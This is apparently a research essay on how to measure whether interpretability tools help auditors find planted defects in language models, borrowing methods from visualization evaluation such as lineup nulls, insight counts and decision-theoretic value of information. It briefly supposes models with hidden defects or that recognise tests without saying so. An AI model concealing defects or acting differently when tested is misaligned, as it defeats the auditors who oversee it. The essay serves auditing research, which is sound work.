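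Some charts have nearly the same problem. Li and colleagues mention a published plot in which groups of genes seemed clearly separate, although the groups did not differ. The software had drawn the data from an angle chosen to separate the groups, and with enough variables such an angle exists even in random data. Many interpretability tools also fit something to a model's activations, so this kind of plot is a better comparison for them than a bar chart.

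An auditor's success rate therefore mixes faithfulness with readability. Call a defect "shown" if the tool's output contains true information about it. Then

P(found) = P(shown) × P(found | shown) + P(not shown) × P(found | not shown)

Suppose one tool shows the defect in 90% of models, but so confusingly that auditors notice it only a third of the time. Another shows it in 30% of models, and auditors always notice it. Ignoring lucky guesses, both tools score 30%. The first needs a better display, and the second needs a better method of reading the model, which is probably much harder to develop.

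### A null control for interpretability tools

In a lineup test of an interpretability tool, researchers would train one model with a planted defect and 19 that differ from it only in lacking the defect. They would run the tool on all 20 and ask auditors who have seen none of them before which output is different. If auditors pick the right one much more often than 1 time in 20, the output depends on the defect in a way that people can see.

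If the auditors do no better than chance, either the tool missed the defect or they couldn't read its output. The researchers know what defect they planted, so they can check which by replacing the tool's output with one they write themselves. Their version states the defect correctly, in the tool's usual style and at its usual length. If the auditors now identify the defect easily, the format is readable and the tool missed it. If they still fail, the format is at least part of the problem.

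An ordinary audit can use the same control. In addition to the groups with and without the tool, a third group would receive output that the tool produced for a clean model, without being told this. Suppose auditors find the defect 10% of the time without the tool, 18% with the clean model's output and 30% with the real output. The tool raises the success rate by 20 points, but 8 of those points come from having something to read, perhaps because it gives auditors ideas or keeps them working longer. The other 12 depend on what the tool picked up from the defective model.

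The choice of null affects what a test can show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper treats plausible explanations of random networks as the same kind of artefact, and argues that researchers should test each finding against an explicit alternative. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline. But a random network's activations still carry information about its input. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that simple classifiers were 94% accurate when reading a trained model's activations and 84% accurate when reading a random model's, and one of its scores for sparse autoencoders was higher for the random model. Beating a random network shows that a tool's output depends on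 training. To show that the output depends on the defect, researchers have to use a null model trained in the same way without the defect.

The real and null data in a lineup must be drawn in exactly the same way. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) points out that drawing the real data in a different colour ruins the lineup, because viewers can then identify it by colour. Similarly, if only the defective model has had extra training, and that training slightly garbles the tool's output, auditors could pick out the defective model without learning anything about the defect. The clean models therefore need the same amount of extra training, on harmless material.

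Simulating null plots takes almost no compute, but 19 clean models require 19 more training runs. Using fewer clean models and more auditors doesn't fully solve this, because with only four clean models, the defective one has a 1 in 5 chance of producing the oddest output for some unrelated reason, and every auditor might then pick it. Each training run is more useful if researchers plant a different defect in each of 20 models, tell the auditor about one defect, and ask which output comes from the model that has it. The other 19 models serve as nulls, and each of the 20 can be the target in turn. This test is easier than a real audit, where nobody tells the auditor what to look for, so a tool that fails the test is unlikely to help in a real audit.

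## Counting the insights people gain

Some visualization researchers stopped setting tasks because a set task tests only whether people can find something the experimenter already thought to ask about. This objection is more basic than Plaisant's complaint that the tasks were too simple. *Value-Driven Evaluation of Visualizations* (Stasko, 2014) gives the example of a data set on car models. An experimenter might ask which cars have the best fuel economy or what a Ford Taurus costs. Anyone could answer such questions with a spreadsheet, so good scores would show that people can read the display but not that they need it.

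Audits have the same problem. An auditor who suspects that a model flatters its users can test for flattery without looking at the model's activations. Finding a defect that nobody suspects is much harder, and a list of questions written in advance tests that ability poorly.

Researchers who count insights have to decide what counts as one. In *What Exactly is an Insight?*, Battle and Ottley reviewed 41 papers and found four main definitions: a remark about the data, a statistical fact such as a correlation, a hypothesis to test later, and a link between a finding and something someone already knew. Remarks are the easiest to count, and the best-known insight-counting experiment counted them.

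### Five tools for reading gene data

Saraiya, North and Duca (2005), in *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations*, compared five programs for displaying microarray data, which record how active each of many genes is under different conditions. They used three data sets:

- 1,060 genes at five points in time after influenza infected human kidney cells
- 861 genes in lung cells infected with one of three strains of influenza
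- 170 genes in 48 people with lupus and 42 healthy people

The 30 participants had degrees in biological fields and knew about microarrays. Each worked with one data set and one tool they had never used, with only two people for each combination of tool and data set. They had a 15-minute tutorial and wrote down the questions they would normally ask about such data. Then they explored the data, thinking aloud, until they felt they would learn nothing more. Every 10 to 15 minutes they estimated what percentage of the possible insight they had gained.

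The researchers filmed the sessions and counted every distinct observation about the data as an insight. They coded each one in several ways:

- **Time:** how long the participant took to reach it, not counting the tutorial.
- **Domain value:** a biologist's score from 1 to 5. "Gene A is high in experiment B" would earn 1 or 2 points, an observation about a particular biological process 3, and one that confirmed, refuted or created a hypothesis 4 or 5.
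- **Correctness:** whether the participant had misread the display, as judged by a biologist and a visualization expert together.
- **Directed or unexpected:** whether the insight answered one of the questions the participant had written down beforehand.
- **Breadth or depth:** whether it described a general trend or a specific detail.

They also noted which insights led to new hypotheses and sorted all the insights by subject, such as overall gene activity or details of single genes.

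| Tool | Main display | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Clusterview | Heat-map of gene activity | Quickest first insight; did well on the lupus data |
| TimeSearcher | Line graphs that users search by drawing boxes | More than twice as many insights on the time series as on either other data set |
| HCE | Heat-map that puts similar rows and columns together | Best on the virus data, with five unexpected insights; poor on the rest |
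| Spotfire | Many linked charts with sliders for filtering | Most insights and highest total value overall |
| GeneSpring | The widest range of charts | Slowest first insight; two of six users gave up after about 45 minutes |

Spotfire's total value was significantly higher than GeneSpring's. HCE's total was even lower, but its results varied so much between data sets that the difference from Spotfire wasn't significant. Only six people used each tool, so Saraiya and colleagues recommend reading the results as general tendencies.

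HCE's failures show how much depends on training. Its reordering scrambled the time points in one data set and broke up the patient and healthy groups in another. Users could have turned the reordering off, but the tutorial hadn't mentioned this option and none of the four people affected asked about it. HCE was also the only tool that led to incorrect insights. These came from two users, who had probably misread the colours or the reordered rows and columns. An interpretability tool could likewise fail a test because of one default setting that its developers would have known to change.

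New hypotheses were rare, though Spotfire led to three and Clusterview to two. Nearly all the insights were broad, so Saraiya and colleagues gave up on comparing broad insights with deep ones. Participants with more biological expertise did no better than novices. The researchers think this is because the tools showed numerical patterns without connecting them to known biology, so experts had little chance to use what they knew. They also suspect that people would have examined data from their own experiments more closely.

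The percentages that participants gave along the way, as estimates of how much they had learned, can be checked against their insight counts. On the lupus data, people using Spotfire and Clusterview gained about the same amount of insight, but the Spotfire users felt they had learned much more. With both Spotfire and GeneSpring, people's estimates kept rising after they had stopped reporting anything new. Exploring the same data in more charts seems to have made them more confident without teaching them more. The estimates ranked the tools in roughly the same order as the insight counts did on two of the three data sets, but an auditor's feeling of understanding a model better is still a weak substitute for a list of findings.

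### What the counts leave out

Saraiya, North and Duca (2010) compared insight counts with set tasks for evaluating the same kind of display in *Comparing benchmark task and insight evaluation methods on timeseries graph visualizations*. They had never meant one method to replace the other, and in the 2005 paper they still recommended set tasks for detailed tests of specific features. The two methods also miss different things. HCE's five unexpected insights answered none of the questions its users had written down, so the tool would have received no credit for them on a task list drawn from those questions. An insight count can't show that a display makes an essential fact hard to find, because people rarely mention what they haven't noticed.

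Other researchers have found the codes hard to use. *To Score or Not to Score?* (Smuc, Mayr and colleagues, 2009) applied them to two new displays for planning staff schedules. Deep insights tended to be about details and to have high domain value, so the three codes partly measured the same thing, and adding them would count it more than once. The totals showed which display produced more insights but not how to improve either one.

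Smuc and colleagues refined insight counting by separating insights about the data from insights about the tool, such as "the more green, the fewer assignments". People often needed to understand the tool before they could learn anything from the data. In an audit, researchers should score the two kinds separately. Someone who works out that a sparse autoencoder's labels don't fit its weaker activations has learned something useful about the tool, but not yet whether the model has a defect.

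### Stasko's formula and the ICE-T questionnaire

Watching hours of video and finding experts to code it is expensive. Stasko proposed a broader and simpler account of what a display is worth:

V = T + I + E + C

In Stasko's formula for the value of a visualization, T is the time it saves in answering a wide range of questions, I is the insights and new questions it prompts, E is how well it conveys the essence of the data, and C is the confidence, knowledge and trust it gives people about the data and its context. Stasko didn't say how to measure these or how to weight them, so the formula is really a checklist.

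*A Heuristic Approach to Value-Driven Evaluation of Visualizations* (Wall, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2018) turned it into a questionnaire called ICE-T. Experts rate a display from 1 to 7 on 21 statements, such as "The visualization shows multiple perspectives about the data". The ratings are averaged in steps to give each of the four parts a score, and the overall score is the average of those four. Fifteen visualization experts tested the questionnaire on three student projects that displayed the same data on American colleges. The projects scored 5.30, 4.67 and 3.96, in the same order as the course instructors' grades. Eleven of the experts gave the top project their highest score, and none gave it their lowest. Wall and colleagues estimate that five raters would be enough for consistent results.

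This method takes little effort and gives reasonably consistent results, but they only show that experts agree with one another and with the instructors. Nobody measured whether people learned more from the top project. Many of the experts who sent comments were sceptical of the method, and two said they would have preferred a task or an imagined user to keep in mind.

An early version of one statement said that the display "highlights potential data issues" such as missing or duplicate values. Raters who saw no issues couldn't tell whether the data had none or the display was hiding them. Wall and colleagues changed the statement to say that the display would highlight such issues if there were any. This is easier to rate, but raters have to guess at something that an experimenter could test by deleting some values and seeing who notices. The project that came second overall scored highest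 on this statement, because missing values showed up in it as zeros. For an auditor, that score might matter more than everything else on the questionnaire, but it has little effect on an average over 21 statements.

### When most insights are false

The biggest problem with counting insights is that people see patterns in noise. Saraiya and colleagues counted an insight as incorrect if the participant had misread the display, and by that standard only HCE users reported incorrect insights. But a participant could describe the display accurately and still be wrong about the biology if the pattern was an accident of the sample.

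*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested for this second kind of error with synthetic data, so the researchers knew which relationships were real. Participants explored the data freely and reported "any reliable observations". The researchers translated each observation into a claim they could check, such as one about an average or a correlation. More than 60% of the claims were false.

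The cause is a familiar one in statistics. If each of m comparisons has a probability α of looking meaningful by chance, and the comparisons are independent, then

P(at least one false finding) = 1 − (1 − α)^m

At a 5% significance level, ten comparisons give a 40% chance of at least one false finding. Someone exploring data makes many more than ten, mostly without noticing, because they compare every chart they glance at with what they expected to see. In *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, Pu and Kay (2018) recall that the statistician John Tukey called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed.

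Auditors who use interpretability tools may make far more comparisons than this. Suppose an auditor reads the labels of 1,000 features, five of which reflect a defect. She spots all five, but 5% of the others also look suspicious to her, so about 50 of her 55 leads are false. Zgraggen and colleagues found that a correction for chance worked about as well as checking each insight against fresh data, but it had to account for every comparison people made, including those that led to no insight. An audit would therefore need a record of every label the auditor reads, including those she doesn't report.

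The 60% figure probably overstates how careless people are when something is at stake. *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) points out that Zgraggen's participants lost nothing by reporting a false insight, so they may have tried to report as many as possible. It also cites an experiment by Battle and Heer in which people answered specific questions about their data and got at most a quarter wrong. Open-ended exploration plausibly produces more errors than set questions do, although the two figures measure slightly different things and Battle and Heer's participants may have been better with data.

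In their own experiment, Sarma and colleagues paid people according to the quality of their decisions. Participants saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at once, each showing the profits of 20 shops from a region of 200, and decided which regions were profitable on average. When the charts showed how uncertain the average was, people did better than a statistical test that didn't correct for the number of charts, but worse than one with a standard correction. When the charts showed only the individual shops, people did worse than the uncorrected test. So payment alone didn't solve the problem, and the display made a difference. Few interpretability tools show how uncertain their output is. A feature label usually looks the same whether it fits nearly all of the feature's activity or very little of it.

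### Checking an insight about a model

An insight about a model is best treated as a hypothesis about its behaviour, one of the definitions of insight that Battle and Ottley found. Saraiya and colleagues could ask a biologist who knew the gene data to score each insight. Nobody knows a large language model well enough to score insights this way, but researchers can test hypotheses by experimenting on a model much more easily than on a lupus patient.

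Karvonen and colleagues, for example, asked the open model Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. For the inputs 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. An auditor might suspect that the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake. To check, the researchers' agent renamed them "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code unchanged. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the new ones.

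A full investigation of this kind, with 10 to 15 experiments, cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model. This is far cheaper than an expert's time, so researchers could afford to check every insight in a study, at least those about behaviour that depends on the prompt.

A successful experiment can confirm a prediction without confirming the explanation behind it. Renaming the parameters shows that the names affect the answer, but it doesn't establish the investigating agent's explanation that the model "over-indexes" on them, because another explanation might predict the same outcome. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that many of their agent's explanations are partly wrong, so they use only the measured outcomes as ground truth. Researchers who score auditors' insights could do the same by having auditors turn each insight into a prediction before anyone runs the test.

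Some effects are also too fragile to count. A slight rewording of a prompt can change a character's name from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason, and an auditor who tried that rewording would seem to have found a cause. Karvonen and colleagues therefore had an agent redo each edit from a short description, and about 90% of the effects replicated.

Researchers can't settle every question by editing the prompt. If an auditor thinks that a model has recognised a test without saying so, there may be no edit that removes only the model's suspicion. Researchers can try changing the activations instead, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", but this works only if they have already found the right thing to change. Insight scores will therefore be least reliable in these cases, which are also the ones where auditors most need interpretability tools.

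### Insights that need no tool

People may reach a correct insight without any help from the tool. Developers often say that interpretability tools are good for suggesting hypotheses, even if their output isn't reliable enough to confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this claim on four published cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a model's behaviour. Karvonen's team described each behaviour without mentioning the cause, and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses. Both models' training data ended before the four cases were published, so they couldn't have memorised the answers from that paper. Another model judged whether any guess matched the published cause.

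The table gives the number of samples, out of ten, in which the cause was the first guess or among the first three.

| Behaviour | Cause found with the tool | Opus 4.1: first / top three | Opus 4.5: first / top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in Russian to an English prompt | Training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Gives the right answer and ignores a calculator's wrong output | The model had already worked out the answer itself | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
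| Completes a rhyming couplet | The model had a rhyme in mind before starting the second line | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
| Keeps giving a wrong answer despite correct reasoning | The model had memorised the wrong answer in training | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

The cause was the first guess in 57 of the 80 samples and among the first three in 74. The test is small, and whoever wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which could have affected the wording. The couplet is also a doubtful case, because Anthropic had described this kind of planning in an earlier model in 2025, and the newer guesser may have known about it. Still, these cases should be among the tool's better ones, since its developers chose to publish them.

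An insight should therefore count in a tool's favour only to the extent that an auditor couldn't have had it without the tool. Saraiya and colleagues had a mild version of this rule when they separated unexpected insights from answers to questions that participants had written down. A stricter version would have a second group of auditors, without the tool, list hypotheses about the same behaviour. A tool's score could then be

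score = Σ (1 − qᵢ) − λF

where the sum runs over the insights that experiments confirm, qᵢ is how often the second group has insight i among its first k guesses, F is the number of insights that experiments refute, and λ is the cost of following a false lead relative to the value of a true one. The penalty deals with the problem that Sarma and colleagues identified, since auditors would no longer gain by reporting everything they can think of.

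If we assume the four published causes are correct and ignore the penalty, the tool could score at most 4. With k = 3, it scores 0.2 against Opus 4.1's guesses and 0.4 against Opus 4.5's. With k = 1, it scores 0.9 and 1.4. The choice of k makes a big difference because an auditor can't tell from a list of three guesses which one is right. If the tool picks out the right one, it is useful even though the auditor could have thought of it.

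How useful a tool is depends on how hard it is to test a guess. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model could nearly always produce a roughly correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses. At the prices they paid in their own investigations, testing 100 guesses would cost around $15, plus the cost of running the model under study. An auditor could test them all, so k should be large and the tool deserves little credit. Where there is no clean experiment, k should be small, and a tool that could reliably narrow the list would be very valuable. There is little evidence so far that current tools can do this. In Karvonen and colleagues' main experiment, the tools didn't help an agent predict which edits would change a model's behaviour.

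The guess test also starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may be good at other jobs, such as scanning many transcripts for signs of something odd, or suggesting what the planted defect in a model organism might be. The insight that a model does something strange in some situation could be hard to guess, even when the cause is easy to guess.

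### Do task scores undervalue understanding?

Interpretability researchers have a similar dispute over set tasks. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely to what it called pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers start from a concrete safety problem, try simple methods first, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem and have answers they can check.

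Defenders of open-ended understanding object, much as Stasko did, that such tasks reward only what researchers already know they want. Someone who understands how a model works should be able to answer questions nobody has asked yet, including ones about future models that misbehave in new ways. A task score can also favour a shortcut over an explanation. For example, a simple classifier might detect one kind of deception very accurately but be useless for the next kind. A new method may also need years of work before it beats simple methods at anything, so judging it by its current score could end a promising line of research too early.

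The evidence on insights mostly supports the pragmatic side. People who explore freely report many things that aren't true, they can feel they are still learning after they have stopped, and some impressive discoveries turn out to be easy to guess. Relying on a sense of understanding gives a researcher no protection against these problems. But the defenders are right that the choice of proxy task matters a great deal. Karvonen and colleagues admit that their task is only as good as its overlap with what people use the tools for, and it covers only behaviour that an edit to the prompt can explain.

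An experiment could settle part of the disagreement. Researchers could let one group of auditors study a model freely with a tool, and have another group spend the same time on it with black-box access. They would then take away the tool and the model and ask both groups to predict the model's behaviour in situations chosen by someone who hadn't seen either group's work. Researchers could check the answers, but the auditors couldn't have prepared for the questions. If the tool gives people a general understanding of the model, the first group should do better. A tie would count against the tool, though it wouldn't rule out the kind of understanding that takes years to become useful.

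## How much a tool could help and how much it does

If a tool raises auditors' success rate by ten percentage points, that gain could be nearly all of the improvement its output made possible, or only a small part of it.

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced a scale for telling these cases apart in experiments on charts, and Guo and colleagues later applied it to explanations of AI models. The scale compares real people with an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities and reasons without mistakes. This ideal only marks the ends of the scale, so the method doesn't assume that people think this way.

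### The ends of the scale

To use the scale, researchers describe a task as a decision with four parts:

- **State:** the fact that matters for the decision and that the decision-maker doesn't know, such as whether a model is defective.
- **Signal:** what the decision-maker sees, such as a chart or a tool's output.
- **Action:** what the decision-maker chooses, such as releasing the model or holding it back.
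- **Payoff:** a score for each combination of action and state.

They also need to know how often each state occurs, and how often each signal goes with it.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with someone who decides each night whether to salt a parking lot. The person loses 100 points for leaving it unsalted on a freezing night and 10 for salting it needlessly. The forecast low is always 5°C, but the forecast's uncertainty varies, so the chance of freezing is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often.

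The rational baseline is the best average payoff for someone who never sees the signal. The chance of freezing averages 8%, so the best fixed policy is never to salt, which scores −7.96. The rational benchmark is the best average payoff for someone who sees the signal and uses it perfectly. Given a chart of the uncertainty, the ideal decision-maker salts on the two riskier kinds of night and scores −5.69. The value of information is the difference, 2.27 points. In symbols,

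R∅ = maxₐ E[S(a, θ)]

R_V = E_v[ maxₐ E[S(a, θ) | v] ]

Δ = R_V − R∅

where θ is the state, v the signal, a the action, S the payoff and E an average. A chart that shows only the forecast temperature looks the same every night, so it has a value of zero however easy it is to read.

An impressive result can look ordinary when compared with the baseline. In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people used various displays of predicted arrival times to decide when to leave for a bus. With one of the best displays, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the highest possible payoff. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who ignored the display and always left at the same well-chosen time would have earned between 90% and 96% of the highest possible payoff, depending on the scenario.

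### An audit in numbers

The same calculation works for a hypothetical audit in which a fifth of the models are defective. Releasing a defective model incurs a loss of 10, holding back a clean one incurs a loss of 2, and the right decision incurs no loss. A tool flags 70% of defective models and 10% of clean ones.

| Policy | Average payoff per model |
|---|---|
| Release every model | −2.00 |
| Hold back every model | −1.60 |
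| Hold back models with an alarm | −0.76 |
| Hold back half of the models with an alarm | −1.38 |
| Always decide correctly | 0 |

Without the tool, the best policy is to hold back every model, which gives a baseline score of −1.60 per model. If 20 of 100 models are defective, the tool raises an alarm on 14 of them and on 8 of the 80 clean ones. An auditor who follows it holds back the 8 clean models, which scores −16, and releases the 6 defective ones it missed, which scores −60. The total is −76, or −0.76 per model. The tool's potential gain is therefore 0.84, a little over half of what a perfect tool would bring.

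An auditor who ignores half the alarms at random releases 7 more defective models and 4 more clean ones. The defective models add 70 to the cost and the clean ones subtract 8, so she scores −1.38. Her gain over the baseline is 0.22, about a quarter of the gain the tool made possible.

If only 1% of models are defective, the tool raises 106 alarms among 1,000 models, and 7 of them are real. Holding back all 106 flagged models would prevent losses of 70 but cause losses of 198. The auditor should therefore release every model, with or without an alarm, so the tool has no value even though it is as accurate as before. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) includes a similar condition in its definition of useful interpretability research, which must lead to actions that people would not otherwise have taken.

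This conclusion depends on the costs and the available actions. If releasing a defective model cost 100, the same tool would be worth 0.50 per model even at a rate of 1%. The tool would also have some value if auditors could examine a model more closely after an alarm. A conclusive check that cost 0.2 would not be worth running on every model, but it would be worth running on the 106 that triggered alarms.

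The share of defective models can also change which of two tools is better. Suppose a second tool catches 90% of defective models but also raises an alarm on 30% of clean ones. With the original costs and a fifth of models defective, its value is 0.92, against 0.84 for the tool above. When only 5% are defective, the second tool is worth nothing because most of its alarms are false, while the first is still worth 0.16. Studies of model organisms usually contain a far higher share of defective models than an auditor would meet in practice, so their rankings of tools may not hold there. If researchers publish hit and false-alarm rates separately, readers can calculate a tool's value using their own costs and base rates.

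### Where the gain goes missing

The behavioural value is what real users gain. Wu and colleagues measure it by comparing users' average payoff, B, with the rational baseline, and count anything below the baseline as zero. Guo and colleagues instead compare users who have the explanation with users who don't, and the difference is the uplift that a utility test measures.

The uplift from a tool can differ a lot from the value of its information. Suppose that auditors without the tool release every model, perhaps because they don't realise how common defects are, and that auditors with the tool follow it perfectly. The uplift is 2.00 − 0.76 = 1.24, but the value of the tool's information is only 0.84. The other 0.40 comes from correcting a bad policy, and telling the auditors that a fifth of models are defective could have corrected it without the tool. Guo and colleagues treat an uplift larger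 than the value of information as a sign of a badly designed task.

Usually the problem is the opposite, and users gain less than they could. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists the usual reasons, which are that people misread a signal or give it too much or too little weight. Wu and colleagues have a way of separating failures to take in the information from failures to use it. They work out what an ideal decision-maker could score from the users' answers alone, and call this the calibrated score, R_B. Then

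belief loss = (R_V − R_B) / Δ

optimisation loss = (R_B − B) / Δ

Two auditors could both see the tool's alarms but release every model, so that each scores −2. Suppose the first puts the chance of a defect at 10% whether or not there is an alarm. The second says 15% after an alarm and 2% otherwise, and releases the models because 15% is just below 1 in 6, the chance above which holding a model back is the better choice. Nobody could learn anything from the first auditor's answers, so her calibrated score is the baseline and her belief loss is 100%. The second auditor's answers reveal every alarm. An ideal decision-maker would know that the chance of a defect is 64% when she says 15%, and could score −0.76 from her answers, so her belief loss is zero and her whole shortfall is optimisation loss. The first auditor may need a better display, while the second only needs to know how reliable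 the alarms are.

The two would look identical if auditors gave only yes-or-no answers, which is a good reason to ask them for probabilities. In an experiment by Kale and colleagues, people saw charts of predicted scores in a fantasy sports game and decided whether to pay for a new player. Wu and colleagues found that the participants' decisions were close to the best possible given what they had taken in, but their stated probabilities were badly calibrated. Once corrected, those probabilities contained a good share of the charts' information.

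The scale works only if the state varies. The ideal decision-maker knows the design of the experiment, so if every auditor studies the same model with the same planted motive, it already knows the answer and the value of information is zero. Researchers can still measure an uplift with one model, as Anthropic did with its variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, but to work out how large the uplift could have been, they need a collection of models with different defects, and preferably some with none.

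### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove a result that sounds fatal to explanations. Call the model's input X, its prediction Ŷ and the explanation Z. Their Proposition 1 states that if a fixed procedure computes Z from X and Ŷ, then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

where R is the best average payoff for someone who sees the items in brackets. To an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the prediction, the explanation is worth nothing.

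The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell that a signal produced from another signal, without knowledge of the state, can't be worth more than the original in any decision. Anyone who has X and Ŷ can compute Z, so adding Z can't increase the pair's value. Adding Z can't reduce that value either, because anyone can ignore Z, so the pair is worth the same as all three. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) had already made this point in passing. By the same reasoning, even the prediction adds nothing for someone who sees everything the model sees.

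A pocket calculator is worthless to an ideal reasoner for the same reason, since its output follows from the numbers typed in. People still buy calculators, because they can't do long sums in their heads. Guo and colleagues conclude that an explanation's value must lie in helping people whose reasoning is limited, and they describe some ways in which it could:

- Someone who takes in only a blurred version of the input may find it easier to learn how the explanation relates to the truth than how the input does.
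- Someone who has the right beliefs but chooses carelessly can use the explanation to judge whether the AI's prediction is correct, and then rely on the prediction.
- Someone who knows nothing about how inputs, predictions and outcomes are related gets no help, unless the explanation directly gives the chance that the prediction is correct.

Because of this result, Guo and colleagues set the upper limit for any explanation at R(X) − R∅, the full value of the input. They also ask how much of that value the explanation would provide by itself. In a demonstration with chest X-rays and a biopsy decision, the full value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score. None of the four kinds of explanation they tried came close to providing that much alone, so a physician would still have to get most of the benefit from the X-ray.

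The proposition assumes that one known model makes every prediction and that the unknown fact lies outside the model, in a patient for example. In an audit, the unknown fact is about the model. Given a stamped film from a sick patient, the invented pneumonia model that relied on a stamp in the corner of the film and a sound model might both put the probability at 91%. An auditor couldn't tell from the input and prediction which model she had. She could tell from a faithful saliency map, which would mark the stamp only for the model that relied on it, because the tool also uses the model's weights. The corollary fails in audits too, because the answer to a randomly picked prompt may carry information about which model gave it, even though the prompt alone carries none.

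A tool that reads weights the auditor hasn't seen can therefore give even an ideal auditor new information. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on this gain. The limit is zero if the tool's output adds no information about the model's behaviour beyond what the auditor's questions and the model's answers already provide.

Every white-box interpretability tool computes its output from the model's weights and inputs, so it can't add anything for an ideal reasoner who has both. An AI company that audits its own model has both, so its tools are useful only because its staff can't read billions of numbers.

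### Random highlights and fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan ran the experiment in which randomly highlighted words improved people's judgements (*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, 2018). They asked people recruited online to judge whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or fake. Some participants also saw a simple classifier's prediction, and the classifier labelled about 87% of the reviews correctly. Each group had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews.

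| What people saw with the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Classifier's verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Verdict and a heat-map of the ten words with the most weight | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Another group saw the verdict and a heat-map that highlighted words at random. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and measured each explanation's behavioural value against the verdict alone. Real heat-maps added 0.10 to accuracy, similar reviews added 0.08, and random heat-maps added 0.07. The 95% confidence intervals for real and random heat-maps overlap (0.07 to 0.13 and 0.03 to 0.10).

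Random highlights carry no information about whether a review is fake. They probably helped because they made people more willing to follow the classifier. If someone follows a share f of the verdicts, and follows right and wrong ones equally often, then

accuracy = 0.87f + 0.13(1 − f) = 0.13 + 0.74f

People followed 73.4% of the classifier's verdicts when shown random highlights and 78.7% when shown real ones. The formula predicts accuracies of 67% and 71%, close to the measured values of about 69% and 72.5%. So most of the benefit of both kinds of heat-map seems to come from people deferring to the classifier more often. Falsely telling people that the classifier was right only half the time also made them more accurate than showing the verdict without comment.

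Someone who accepted every one of the classifier's verdicts would have got 87% right, more than any of the groups. The explanations led people to accept more of the verdicts, but not all of them, and accepting them all requires no explanation. If the classifier had been less accurate than its users, accepting more of its verdicts would have made their answers worse.

The heat-map would have scored the full 0.10 in a utility test without a random control. Only about 0.03 of this depends on which words it highlights, and that estimate is uncertain. But Lai and Tan found that people followed the classifier significantly more often with real highlights than with random ones, so the choice of words had some effect.

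Language models that write audit reports can also be influenced by irrelevant evidence. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write reports on 60 passages from AI policy documents. In some conditions, Qwen also received the output of interpretability tools that Yoo had run on another model, Gemma 2 2B. The reports cited an average of 10.13 pieces of this evidence when it came from the right passage and 9.65 when Yoo swapped in evidence from a different passage. Human reviewers rated 39 of the 60 reports with swapped evidence high on both correctness and misuse of evidence. Qwen could assess a passage correctly from its text, even if the evidence it cited was irrelevant.

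Even with the correct internal evidence, reports were less useful than with a short summary and selected quotations (4.00 against 4.68 out of 5). Proposition 1 suggests that the internal evidence had little to offer because the question was what the passage meant, and a fixed model had computed the tools' output from that passage. Yoo therefore warns against using the results to rank tools for audits that study the model itself.

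### Checking for room to improve

Researchers can estimate whether an explanation has anything to offer before they test it on users. They first have people do the task without it and record their decisions, A. The information that the explanation could add to what people already use is then

R(A, Z) − R(A)

Guo and colleagues applied this calculation to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Most people can do this well unaided, and nearly all the explanations had a complementary value of about zero. Their measured effect on accuracy was also close to zero, between −0.02 and 0.01. The calculation would have predicted this result before anyone ran the full experiment.

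In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the idea to design a better explanation. In their experiment, 421 people guessed house prices from six facts about each house, then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers had disguised two of the facts as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales, so people could hardly use them. One AI used all six facts. Another used only the four that people could understand, but was about as accurate.

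When people worked with the AI that used all six facts, its prediction alone reduced their average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding a standard explanation, which listed how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction, made little difference (5.88 points). A version that also highlighted the facts that gave the AI information people lacked reduced the error by 6.94 points. With the other AI, which had less information to add, error fell by only 5.31 points with the same highlighting. The experiment's design favoured the method, because the researchers had created the gap in people's knowledge themselves. In auditing, an equivalent tool would point out what a competent auditor had probably missed, instead of listing whatever is most active in the model.

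### A toy audit for toxic training data

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues also applied their method to a small audit. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. For each test prompt, they picked one model at random to continue the text. The auditor saw the prompt, the continuation and the labels of up to five sparse-autoencoder features, and had to decide which model had written the continuation.

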